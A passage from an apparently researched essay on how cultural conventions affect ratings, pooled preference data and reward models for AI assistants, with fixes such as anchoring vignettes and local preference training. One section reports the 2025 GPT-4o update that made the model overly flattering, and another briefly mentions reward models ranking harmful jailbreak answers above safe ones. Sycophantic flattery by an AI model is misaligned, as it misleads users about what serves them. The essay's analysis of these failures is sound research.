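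More ratings from each person make it easier to judge how strong their preferences are. Suppose both people have scored a hundred other responses, and the moderate rater's scores have a standard deviation of 4 and the emphatic rater's 40. The gaps of 10 and 100 points are then both 2.5 standard deviations, so each rater has a strong preference by their own standards. If the moderate rater's standard deviation were 20, the 10-point gap would be only half a standard deviation, and it would be fair to conclude that this person had only a weak preference.

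However, standardising the ratings assumes that the two raters saw equally varied responses and care about them equally overall. Someone who has seen only competent edits has good reason to give them all similar scores. Harzing and colleagues mention advice, given for much the same reason, to standardise only when a questionnaire covers many different subjects.

Standardising also removes differences between groups' average scores, even when they reflect real differences in quality. Suppose an assistant handles Tamil badly, and its Tamil-speaking users give it mostly 2s while its English-speaking users give it mostly 4s. Subtracting each rater's average brings both groups' averages to zero, so a developer who looked only at the standardised scores would miss that the product is worse in Tamil. With the raw scores, the developer could make the opposite mistake, because a lower average in Japan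 than in Brazil might reflect either worse answers or the habits that Harzing found.

The scores alone can't show which is the case. The developer needs other evidence, such as responses to a task with a known goal or to a set of described examples that everyone rates, a method survey researchers sometimes use. Asking people to rank responses avoids the problem of scale use. Harzing and colleagues had students choose and order the best three solutions to a management problem, and found that countries then grouped together in ways that matched earlier research on culture better than they did with ratings. The ranked questions covered different subjects from the rated ones, so the format may not explain all of the improvement. A ranking also can't record that a user disliked every option.

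Extreme and middle responding have little effect on pairwise comparisons, the usual input to a reward model, as long as raters have to pick one response. A "no difference" button could bring middle responding back, because a moderate rater might press it for a pair where an emphatic rater would pick a winner.

### Safety ratings by demographic group

Developers also ask people how harmful an output is, often on a scale, because a "safe" or "unsafe" label doesn't distinguish mild problems from severe ones. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) examined how demographic groups use such scales. In its main dataset, a diverse crowd scored AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt, from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). Trained raters used written guidelines to label the same images safe or unsafe. The researchers divided the crowd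 into 30 combinations of ethnicity, age and gender, such as Latinx Generation Z men.

No direct measure of an image's true severity exists, so the researchers compared each group with a reference. They used the trained raters' verdicts for one analysis and the scores of everyone outside the group for another. They then calculated two measures of how a group's scores respond to severity, each running from 0 to 1:

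- Monotonic precision area is high when each step up the group's scale makes it more likely that the reference counts the image as unsafe.
- Weighted recall area is high when images that the reference counts as unsafe get higher scores from the group than the others do.

A group that gave every safe image 0 and scored the unsafe ones at random from 1 to 4 would do well on the second measure and badly on the first. Its scores would separate safe images from unsafe ones, but images scored 4 would be no worse on average than images scored 1. In simulations, ordinary correlation measures barely detected this pattern. When simulated raters instead lowered many of their scores, the first measure changed little and the second fell.

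When compared with the trained raters, Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest scores on the first measure but scored about the same as other groups on the second. This means they separated safe images from unsafe ones about as well as others did, but their finer distinctions followed the guidelines less closely. When compared with the rest of the crowd, Black groups had the lowest scores on both measures. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd's judgement may miss harms that historically marginalised people notice, and that the guidelines covered those harms better.

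The same raters can therefore look careful or careless depending on which reference their ratings are compared with. A developer who dropped "unreliable" raters would lose mostly Latinx and East Asian people with one reference and mostly Black people with the other. Mishra and colleagues warn against using their measures to exclude groups, and recommend inspecting the images behind a low score.

The kind of harm also made a large difference. Against the trained raters, the first measure came out as follows:

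| | Sexual content | Violence | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Black | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| South Asian | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| East Asian | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Latinx | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Every group did better on sexual content than on bias, and that gap was larger than the gap between any two ethnic groups on the same kind of harm. Latinx raters came last for sexual content but second for violence, so they don't seem to use the scale loosely in general. Age mattered about as much as ethnicity. For sexual content, Generation X scored 0.52 and millennials 0.41.

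Raters in the same ethnic group did not agree with one another very much. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement ranged from 0.23 to 0.27 within groups and from 0.23 to 0.25 with people outside them. East Asian raters agreed with one another slightly less than they agreed with everyone else. Of the 35 people who rated an image from the prompt "stubbed toe nothing gory", one gave it 0, six gave it 4, and the rest were spread in between.

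A second dataset, of 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity, gave similar results, but for different groups of raters. Groups who considered religion important and LGBTQ+ groups scored lower on the first measure when compared with the rest of the crowd. Raters aged 18 to 24 scored highest on the two measures combined, possibly because they knew the slang.

These groups are demographic categories rather than national cultures. The measures also can't separate differences in how groups use the scale from differences in what they consider harmful, because a group that avoids the ends of the scale and a group that objects to different images can both get a low score. The measures are best used to find ratings that need a closer look.

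### What users type next

Most users never fill in a rating scale, but many send another message, and a developer could try to infer from it whether the last answer was any good. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, using ChatGPT conversations in which the users had marked the answers they found dissatisfying. This is a strength of the study, because an outside annotator would have had to guess how the user felt.

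One English-speaking user asked for Instagram profile text for a shop selling Apple Watches, then typed only "SHORTER". The user had marked the answer as dissatisfying. Another user asked for "10 more" ideas and then "5 more". That user had also been dissatisfied, though the request for "5 more" looks like a sign of interest.

Saito and colleagues tried two kinds of method. Classifiers, either trained or given written instructions, label each message as dissatisfied or not. Anomaly detectors turn each message into a list of numbers representing its content and flag those that look unusual. The researchers scored both methods by how well they ranked dissatisfied messages above the rest. Random guessing scores the same as the share of dissatisfied messages, which was 17.8% in English.

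In English, every method beat chance using only the user's follow-up message, but the scores were modest, from 19.1% to 33.1%. A small classifier scored 32.0% when given only the assistant's answer and 33.1% when given only the follow-up message, so much of the available evidence in this dataset was in the answer itself.

Adding the user's previous message to the input improved all eight anomaly detectors, by between 0.7 and 12.8 percentage points, but did not help the classifiers overall. The detectors' gain seems to come from short messages and changes of style. The dissatisfied messages that became easier to detect averaged 10.4 words, compared with 27.6 for those that were already easy to detect, and differed more in style from what the same user had written before. Even with the previous message, the best anomaly detector reached only 32.8%, which the small classifier matched without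 it.

For the other languages, Saito and colleagues had too little data to train anything and used one kind of anomaly detector. These are its scores, in per cent, with OpenAI's tool for turning text into numbers:

| | Dissatisfied messages | Chance | User's message alone | With the assistant's answer | With the user's previous message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 147 of 824 | 17.8 | 20.0 | 27.5 | 32.8 |
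| Polish | 20 of 152 | 13.2 | 15.9 | 37.5 | 16.7 |
| Spanish | 6 of 29 | 20.7 | 25.6 | 41.0 | 30.6 |
| Japanese | 50 of 192 | 26.1 | 31.7 | 35.4 | 30.7 |

The previous message helped a great deal in English, seemed to help somewhat in Spanish, and made almost no difference in Polish and Japanese. With a different tool made for each language, it raised the score by only 0.8 points in English and lowered it in the other three languages, by 15 points in Spanish. The English advantage therefore also depended on the tool.

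The Spanish figures are based on six dissatisfied messages from six conversations. Swapping a dissatisfied message ranked first with an ordinary one ranked second lowers the score by about eight points, more than the five points that the previous message appeared to add. The Polish and Japanese samples are larger but come from only 20 and 26 conversations. The Japanese conversations were new ones that the researchers collected through a crowdsourcing site, so their higher rate of dissatisfaction is weak evidence about Japanese users in general.

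Saito and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory and acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of culture from those of sample size and method. In one example, a Polish user repeated almost the same request for a calculation of parliamentary seats, and the detector missed the dissatisfaction. The user had left out the accents on Polish letters, which may have confused the software, so this could be a language problem rather than a difference in convention. In another, a Japanese user corrected the assistant with "No, that's the one currently airing on terrestrial television" but had not marked the answer as dissatisfying. The researchers suggest that Japanese speakers may express dissatisfaction less explicitly, whereas this user openly contradicted the assistant without being dissatisfied.

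Comparing users with their own usual behavior is still appealing because it doesn't require knowing their nationality. A terse message means little from someone who is always terse. It is unknown whether the comparison works outside English, and these samples are too small to suggest that it doesn't.

### Thumbs, and who clicks them

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can change how a widely used product behaves. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become far too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on these ratings. OpenAI considered the signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believed that user feedback can favour more agreeable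 answers, and that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

OpenAI blamed the thumbs ratings only in part. The update had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because the standard evaluations and trials with a small number of users looked good.

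This was a failure to distinguish what people like in the moment from what serves them, and in its account OpenAI does not attribute any of it to cultural differences. But the episode confirms that clicks can become part of the reward for a model that people use all over the world. If people in different places click for different reasons, training on those clicks could build that difference into the model.

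Clicks also come only from people who choose to click. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant serves 1,000 users in each of two countries and gives 200 of them a bad answer in both:

| | Country 1 | Country 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied users who click thumbs-down | 5% of 200 = 10 | 1% of 200 = 2 |
| Satisfied users who click thumbs-up | 1% of 800 = 8 | 3% of 800 = 24 |
| Share of clicks that are positive | 44% | 92% |

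The assistant is equally good in both countries but looks more than twice as good in the second. Ten of the twelve complaints come from the first country, so a developer who worked through them would mostly fix what bothers people there. Standardising clicks within each user doesn't help, because most users have none.

Saito and colleagues had to discard 50 of 157 English conversations, and 7 of 27 Polish ones, because the conversation ended straight after an answer the user had marked as dissatisfying. This gives a rough sense of how many dissatisfied people leave without saying so in the conversation. These users reported their dissatisfaction only because researchers had asked. In ordinary use, their records would look the same as those of people who got what they needed and left.

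Politeness could make people either less or more likely to click thumbs-down. Someone who would never tell a person that their work was poor might also avoid the button, or might prefer it because a click is private and needs no words. OpenAI's account gives no breakdown by country or language. A developer could find out by asking a random sample of users in each country, including those who have never clicked a rating, whether the last answer met their needs, and comparing their replies with the clicks.

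## Reward models trained on judgements pooled across countries

Asking people to choose between two responses avoids most of the trouble with rating scales, but developers still have to combine the choices of people who follow different conventions. They usually pool these choices in one dataset and train one reward model on it. The model receives the prompt and the responses but no information about who chose between them, so it gives each response the same score for everybody.

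The prompt can tell the model something about an annotator's background. If Koreans judge Korean prompts and Germans judge German ones, the model can learn a different standard for each language. The prompt reveals far less when a Nigerian and an American both judge prompts in plain English. Their nationality and any associated conventions are then hidden context, and the model learns a mixture of the two conventions, which can differ from the result of a simple vote.

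### Ranking by Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what this mixture is. They prove that when the data omit facts that affect people's choices, a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks responses by Borda count. This is a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, voters prefer it to the others:

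$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses and $p(a,b)$ is the share of annotators who prefer response $a$ to response $b$. (The paper's version also compares each response with itself and counts that as a half, which never changes the order.)

Suppose a user's draft gives the wrong date for a battle. The assistant could correct it directly ("The date is wrong"), hedge ("You might want to double-check the date") or leave the error alone. Suppose also that 60% of annotators rank the direct correction first, the hedged one second and no correction last. The other 40% follow a convention that makes blunt correction rude, so they rank the hedged correction first, no correction second and the direct one last.

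| | Preferred to direct | Preferred to hedged | Preferred to none | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct correction | | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Hedged correction | 40% | | 100% | 0.7 |
| No correction | 40% | 0% | | 0.2 |

The hedged correction wins, even though 60% of annotators prefer the direct one. The direct one would have won by 60 to 40 if the developer had left out the response with no correction, which no annotator ranks first.

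This happens because training adjusts the scores until each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number in the data. A response that wins more comparisons overall therefore has to get a higher score. Here the hedged correction scores about 0.31 points above the direct one, which predicts that 58% of annotators would choose it over the direct one, when only 40% do. The scores also predict that 82% would prefer the hedged correction to no correction, when everyone does, and this underestimate offsets the overestimate in the hedged correction's total wins.

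The result also depends on the make-up of the annotator pool. With these two rankings and all three responses, the direct correction wins only if more than two thirds of annotators put it first. A developer who hired 70% from the first group instead of 60% would train a blunt assistant instead of a tactful one. A 60% majority could also make the direct correction win by falsely claiming to prefer no correction to a hedged one. The scores would then be 0.6 for direct, 0.4 for hedged and 0.5 for none. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count can give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences.

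The hedged correction is arguably a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the developer reached it only because the dataset happened to include a response that ignored the error.

Borda count also does not reflect how much each choice matters to the person making it. In an example from the paper, an assistant gives advice on college admissions, mostly to high-income students, who would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The low-income minority badly needs the information, but a reward model trained on everyone's choices will learn to give higher scores to answers that omit it. Averaging numerical ratings could capture how strongly people feel, if they use the scale in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average benefit.

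If differences between annotators are random and affect every response in the same way, a reward model trained on their pooled judgements still ranks responses by average benefit, as it should. Courtesy conventions don't meet this condition, because they lead annotators to judge blunt responses in particular less favourably.

The theorem assumes that annotators compare every pair equally often and that the model can give each response any score. In practice, developers collect far more comparisons for some kinds of response than for others, and a reward model applies what it learns from one prompt to many others. Borda count therefore only approximates how a commercial reward model combines conventions.

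### Predicting a spread of scores

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each response. In one version, it predicts an average $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and training fits them to people's choices through

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

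where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a second version, called categorical, the model spreads probability over a fixed set of evenly spaced scores.

In the battle example, the first version can match all three win rates almost exactly, which single scores cannot do. It would give the direct correction the highest average and by far the widest spread. A developer who goes by the average would choose the direct correction, while one who goes by the low end of each range would choose the hedged one. The developer still has to decide, but can at least see that annotators disagree.

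The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. Annotators chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The reward model had no label showing which half a comparison came from. The researchers calculated $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the response itself accounts for. A low value suggests that hidden context also affects the scores.

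| Training data | $r^2$, average and spread | $r^2$, categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, unlabelled | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The lower values for the combined data show that the method detected that something was missing. It also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. The categorical model did so for 13.4% when the researchers compared the low ends of its ranges. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was then only slightly lower than the ordinary model's (66.2% against 68.2%). The gain depended on this cautious comparison, because the categorical model did worse than the ordinary one, at 32.1%, when the researchers compared its averages instead.

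The two halves of HH-RLHF differed in their instructions, so this is not a test of cultural differences. Developers also can't use the method to find out why people disagree. A wide spread for the direct correction could mean that annotators have different values, follow different conventions or interpret the question differently.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a position paper by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), discusses the last possibility. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another easy to act on. Someone who always interprets the word the same way will answer consistently, so asking the question twice won't reveal the difference. The paper recommends interviewing annotators or using statistical tests, common in psychology, that check whether a question works the same way for different groups. Personalising the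 assistant may be appropriate if people disagree about values, but if they only interpret the question differently, the developer should rewrite it.

Asking annotators the same question more than once helps identify those who have no settled opinion. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who finds a difference between two countries should therefore check whether people in each country would give the same answer again.

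### Three datasets built to study values

Several research teams have collected or generated preference data from many countries. Three of the best-known datasets mainly concern people's values, so they provide only indirect evidence about how people like an assistant to express itself.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers from 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Over one month in late 2023, participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers asked them to spend a third of their conversations on something important to them, a third on something controversial in their community and a third on anything they liked.

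Participants in different regions ranked the models differently. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. However, random samples of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings, so some of these shifts may be due to chance.

The researchers also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. When the group was 100 white Americans instead of a representative group of 100 Americans, average satisfaction across the population seemed to rise, but non-white Americans were worse off, which a developer who checked only the average would have missed. No choice pleased everyone, and even the most popular model in the American sample was the favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside up to three others.

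These models differed in both what they said and how they said it, and PRISM can't fully separate the two. Kirk and colleagues tested whether features such as length, numbered lists, a closing question, refusals and phrases like "As an AI" predicted a response's score. Together, these features explained only 6% of the variation. Style could still matter a lot, because the list did not include directness, hedging or warmth, and the researchers had told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer. The researchers call for better ways of separating style from content.

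Annotators mention style when they describe what they want. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) counted style-related keywords in PRISM's survey answers and in HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators gave reasons for particular choices. Words about tone appeared in 25.5% of PRISM records but only 3.6% of HelpSteer2 records, while words about directness appeared in 8.3% of PRISM records and 14.2% of HelpSteer2 records. People may care about tone in general but think more about getting a direct answer when comparing two responses. However, the two datasets had different participants and questions, and the comparison is not broken down by country.

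The work on Community Alignment in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) began with a survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples of 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw 20 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose among four responses to each. One response was the standard answer from Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers selected the other three to express different values.

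Most of these sets varied along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular ones. The second runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as individual autonomy. People in the same country differed widely on both, but the dimensions did not explain differences between countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompts were about everyday matters rather than politics.

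The 21 language models varied much less than the people. Almost all their English answers fell on the secular and self-expression side, a range that covered only 41% of the participants' scores. When the researchers sampled four answers to a prompt in the usual way, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time on average. Asking a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. In experiments with PRISM's prompts, models trained on comparisons between the usual answers barely moved towards any of the target values. Training on the more varied answers worked much better.

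The same problem could affect style. If all four candidate responses correct an error bluntly, annotators who would prefer a hedged correction can't show it. In the battle example, adding or removing one response changed the winner, but here a missing response would prevent the reward model from learning the preference at all.

The survey also found an unexplained difference between countries in how often people chose the standard Llama answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, French participants 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. With 3,000 people per country, the gap is too large to be chance. It could reflect differences in values, translation quality or how much people liked the answer's style. Careless answering could also contribute, since someone choosing at random would pick the standard answer 25% of the time. Zhang and colleagues left these choices out of their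 main analysis because the standard answer gave one side of the values scale an extra option.

The Community Alignment dataset, which is separate from the survey, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. By contrast, HH-RLHF had 115 annotators, and 28 of them made most of the comparisons. At least ten annotators judged each of 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same responses. Annotators explained 44% of the comparisons in writing. One, for example, liked a response's "measured advice". Researchers could search these explanations for remarks about tone and compare them across countries, although the candidate responses were designed to differ in values and may not differ much in directness.

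*PLURAL* goes furthest towards isolating values. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) started from the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. They took 100 people from each of 20 countries and kept 41 groups of questions about how people ought to live or what society should prioritise. They then used language models to turn each person's answers into invented requests for advice, each with one response the person would probably prefer and one they probably wouldn't. This produced about 500,000 examples.

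A simple program choosing among five countries could identify a person's country 89.4% of the time from their survey answers and 78.0% of the time from the generated responses. The generated responses therefore kept much of the difference in values between countries. Separate models trained for each of the five countries moved closer to that country's scores in a different study of cultural values. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan judged the trained models' answers more typical of their country's values than other models' answers.

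All the examples in PLURAL are in English because Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues wanted to reduce linguistic variation and isolate values. The dataset is therefore useful for studying values but not how people ask for things. Three language models wrote both the requests and the responses, so any difference in politeness between countries comes from those models, not the people surveyed. A reward model trained on PLURAL could learn what many Japanese people value without learning how a Japanese user hedges.

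### Changing the style but not the message

Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, took the opposite approach and varied only the style of the replies. In one conversation, a friend asks what changed after a failed exam. The possible replies all say that failing led to a better study routine, but they range from boastful to humble. With advice from four professors who study culture, the researchers chose six situations, such as accepting food and giving criticism, and eight relationships, such as boss and employee. For each of the 48 combinations, OpenAI's o3 model wrote a conversation with five possible replies.

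Twenty-four annotators, three from each of eight countries, picked the reply that best fitted their own norms. Their answers depended on the relationship as well as the country. Indian annotators, for example, expected more gratitude at work than within the family. The researchers then told five language models the situation, relationship and country, and asked them to pick the most suitable reply. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their average accuracy was as follows (recalculated for China and Korea, where the printed averages are slightly off):

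| Country | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| United States | 64% |
| Netherlands | 64% |
| Nigeria | 59% |
| China | 56% |
| Mexico | 56% |
| Japan | 52% |
| Korea | 52% |
| India | 49% |

Havaldar and colleagues have weak evidence for their conclusion that models adapt best to Western norms. Three people can't represent India or the United States, and the results for the two countries differ by about seven conversations out of 48.

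The scoring method further weakens the comparison. A model's choice counted as correct if it fell within a range based on the three annotators' answers. If they chose the second, third and fourth replies on the scale, any of those three was correct, so a random guess would succeed 60% of the time, compared with 20% if all three annotators chose the same reply. Models would therefore tend to score higher for countries whose annotators disagreed more. The paper doesn't report what random guessing would score, so it is unclear how much better than chance any of these scores are.

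The design is still valuable because, unlike the larger datasets, it separates style from message. Researchers could have a reward model score all five replies and check whether it favours one style everywhere. They would also need annotators to judge replies from an AI assistant, since people may expect a different manner from a machine than from a boss or a neighbour.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested reward models directly in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. Their benchmark, CARB, contains 8,576 questions in ten languages on everyday knowledge, values, safety and idioms. Each question has one culturally appropriate answer and three others, so random guessing would score 25%.

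The best model on CARB, Qwen3-235B, averaged 76.5%, ranging from 70% in Arabic to 83% in German. It scored 71.5% in English, but each language has its own questions, so this doesn't show that it judges English worse. The researchers made the wrong answers by giving language models cultural information that did not fit the question. CARB therefore mostly tests knowledge about a culture, and a high score is weak evidence that a reward model handles polite understatement well.

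One follow-up experiment relates more closely to style. The researchers took 100 examples each in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish and altered the responses. Some versions replaced the central cultural fact. Others rephrased the sentences, changed the language or removed the name of the culture, none of which should matter much. The best reward models' scores changed most when the fact was replaced, while weaker models' scores changed more when only these surface features were different.

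A reward model whose score changes when someone rephrases a sentence might also penalise an answer for polite phrasing. This is an inference, since the researchers tried to keep their changes small and did not vary politeness. They also found that many reward models scored the same answer differently in different languages, and that two of them favoured English.

These weaknesses can affect the finished assistant. The researchers trained assistants with 17 reward models, and the reward models with higher CARB scores produced assistants that did better on three other tests of cultural knowledge. Differences in CARB scores accounted for more than 60% of the variation in those results. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also reduced the influence of surface wording by training a reward model to write down criteria suited to the culture before judging.

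### Geography in safety ratings

Developers also pool judgements about which outputs are safe. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched for safety datasets that recorded where raters came from as well as their age, gender or ethnicity. Only eight of 1,062 candidate records qualified, including PRISM. In one of the eight, 97% of raters came from a single cultural zone, a group of countries with a shared history and similar answers in the World Values Survey.

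The researchers tested whether a rater's cultural zone helped predict ratings after accounting for the individual rater, the item and the rater's demographic group. It did in six of the eight datasets, but the effect was usually small. Adding the zone reduced the unexplained variation between raters by 4.6% on average. The largest reduction, 18.5%, came from a dataset in which raters in each country judged their own set of images, so part of that reduction may reflect differences between the images.

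A small average effect can still matter for particular items. The researchers sorted countries into four groups using the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions and looked for items that only one group would probably judge unsafe. In most of the datasets, these made up about one item in ten. For example, all five raters from countries with traditional and self-expression values objected to an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church, while none of the eight from secular, self-expression countries did. A developer who hired raters only from the second group would have marked the comment as safe.

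The figure of one in ten falls to about 3% under a stricter threshold. Some of these items may also be the result of chance, because a group needed only three raters. Under the looser threshold, an item counted if two raters in a group of three called it unsafe and nobody in the other groups did.

Saakyan and colleagues interpret the differences as evidence about values, but countries in a cultural zone have more in common than values. On graded scales, the researchers generally counted any rating above "completely safe" as unsafe, so a group that avoids the ends of a scale would appear to find more content unsafe even if it held the same opinions as other groups. Conventions about rudeness could also matter, since two people may hold the same view of the Church but disagree about whether an angry remark about it is acceptable in public.

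In the same study, language models could not reliably stand in for raters from each group, but trained models helped identify items on which the groups were likely to disagree. A developer with a limited budget could send those items to a more varied set of raters.

### Measuring a wish separately from its wording

None of these datasets records what someone wanted from an assistant separately from how they expressed it. PRISM comes fairly close because participants judged responses to prompts they had written themselves, so they knew what they had meant. Community Alignment has the same advantage for prompts that annotators wrote, but not for those the researchers supplied. Both datasets include written comments, which may sometimes reveal what a person wanted. But neither records the person's goal before they typed the request, or shows whether an annotator from elsewhere would have understood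 the request.

PLURAL is based on opinions that people gave without any AI system involved. But the answers are still subject to people's habits of agreeing or choosing the middle option, as in other surveys. The questions cover matters such as which qualities children should learn, so the answers can't show how much of a draft someone wants to cut.

Researchers could measure misreading by adding a known goal, such as cutting a draft to 500 words, to PRISM's design. Each writer would ask for the cut in their own way, then choose among four edits that differed in length and tone. Other annotators, some from the same country and some from elsewhere, would see only the request and choose among the same edits. If annotators from elsewhere picked the 900-word edit more often than the writer's compatriots did, the difference would measure how much of the misreading was cultural.

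## Ways to correct for communicative norms, and their costs

Suppose an assistant keeps writing 900-word drafts for users who communicate indirectly and wanted 500 words. Its developer can change how satisfaction is measured, how the model is trained or how it interprets messages, or can have the assistant ask users what they want. Researchers have tested each of these approaches, though mostly on related problems such as cultural knowledge or the tone of an email, and several of the gains are small.

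### Rating the same described cases

A developer who compares satisfaction between countries needs to know how people in each country use the rating scale. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) proposes a method called anchoring vignettes, in which respondents rate themselves and a few invented people on the same scale. Because every respondent rates the same invented people, differences in those ratings reveal differences in how respondents use the scale.

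In their main example, the researchers asked how much say people had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Respondents also rated five people described in vignettes, all of whom lacked clean water. Alison had the most say, since her neighbours were about to elect a candidate who had promised to deal with the problem. Moses had the least, since he couldn't vote and suffered in silence. The researchers replaced each respondent's answer about themselves with its position among the vignettes: 1 for below Moses, 2 for level with him, 3 for between him and the next person, and so on up to 11 for above Alison.

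They surveyed 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico in 2002, not long after Mexican voters had removed the ruling party in an election widely seen as free and fair. In their raw answers, the Chinese respondents reported having more political say than the Mexicans did. The correction reversed this order, and 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated themselves below Moses. No independent measure of political say exists, but the corrected order fits the two political systems much better.

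For an AI assistant, the vignettes could describe edits. In one, a user who needs 500 words gets 900, and in the other the user gets 500. King and colleagues give a simplified formula that works for scores on a continuous scale:

$$\text{position} = \frac{y - z_1}{z_2 - z_1}$$

Here $y$ is the score a person gives their own edit, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the scores they give the bad and good vignettes. Say the moderate rater scores the vignettes 45 and 55 and their own edit 54, while the emphatic rater scores them 0 and 100 and their own edit 70. Their edits' positions between the two vignettes are 0.9 and 0.7, so the moderate rater was more satisfied despite giving a lower score. Standardising each rater's scores would hide an assistant's poor handling of Tamil, but vignettes would not, because Tamil speakers would still score their own edits close to the bad vignette.

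The method depends on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people use the scale the same way for themselves as for the people in the vignettes. This would fail if users were polite about an edit they had just received but frank about one a stranger had received. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands the vignettes the same way. A vignette in which the user "asked for a slightly shorter draft" would violate this assumption because readers would disagree about what that user wanted, so the description has to state the goal as a number.

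Few users will rate two invented edits every time they rate a real one. King and colleagues offer a statistical method that needs only a sample of people to rate the vignettes. It estimates how the thresholds between answers, such as the point where a 3 becomes a 4, vary with characteristics like age or country, then applies those estimates to everyone. This requires far fewer ratings, but it corrects each person's answers using the habits of people with similar characteristics, which may differ from their own.

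Records can sometimes replace vignettes. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, mentions checking people's reports of voting against public records and their health ratings against medical tests. A developer could similarly ask a random sample of users to enter a target length in a separate box, then count the words in the draft they got. But someone who has just typed "500" into a box may well write "Cut it to 500", which removes the indirectness the developer wanted to study. Many goals, such as a warmer tone, also can't be entered as a number.

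### Training on local judgements

Better measurement shows a developer where the assistant fails, but doesn't change how the assistant responds. The obvious next step is to train it on the judgements of people who share the users' conventions.

*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture and 31,700 responses rated by native speakers. These raters gave answers from nine language models a score of 1 to 10 for how well they met local expectations. The researchers then trained four smaller models on the best and worst answer to each question, using direct preference optimization, the method that worked for taarof. GPT-4o scored the trained models' answers by comparing them with human answers, and its scores correlated at 0.93 with those of native speakers.

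| | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Every average score rose, and the local judgements beat general-purpose preference data in 26 of 28 comparisons. Guo and colleagues conclude that models that perform better at the start benefit more. Mistral fits this conclusion because it started lowest and hardly improved, but Llama started almost as low and gained the most in all three languages.

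Additional text in the language helped far more than local preferences did. Further training on Japanese text raised one Llama model's score on the Japanese questions from 2.63 to 5.69, and the local preferences then raised it only to 6.01. So when an assistant does badly in some country, a developer should first check whether the cause is poor command of the language.

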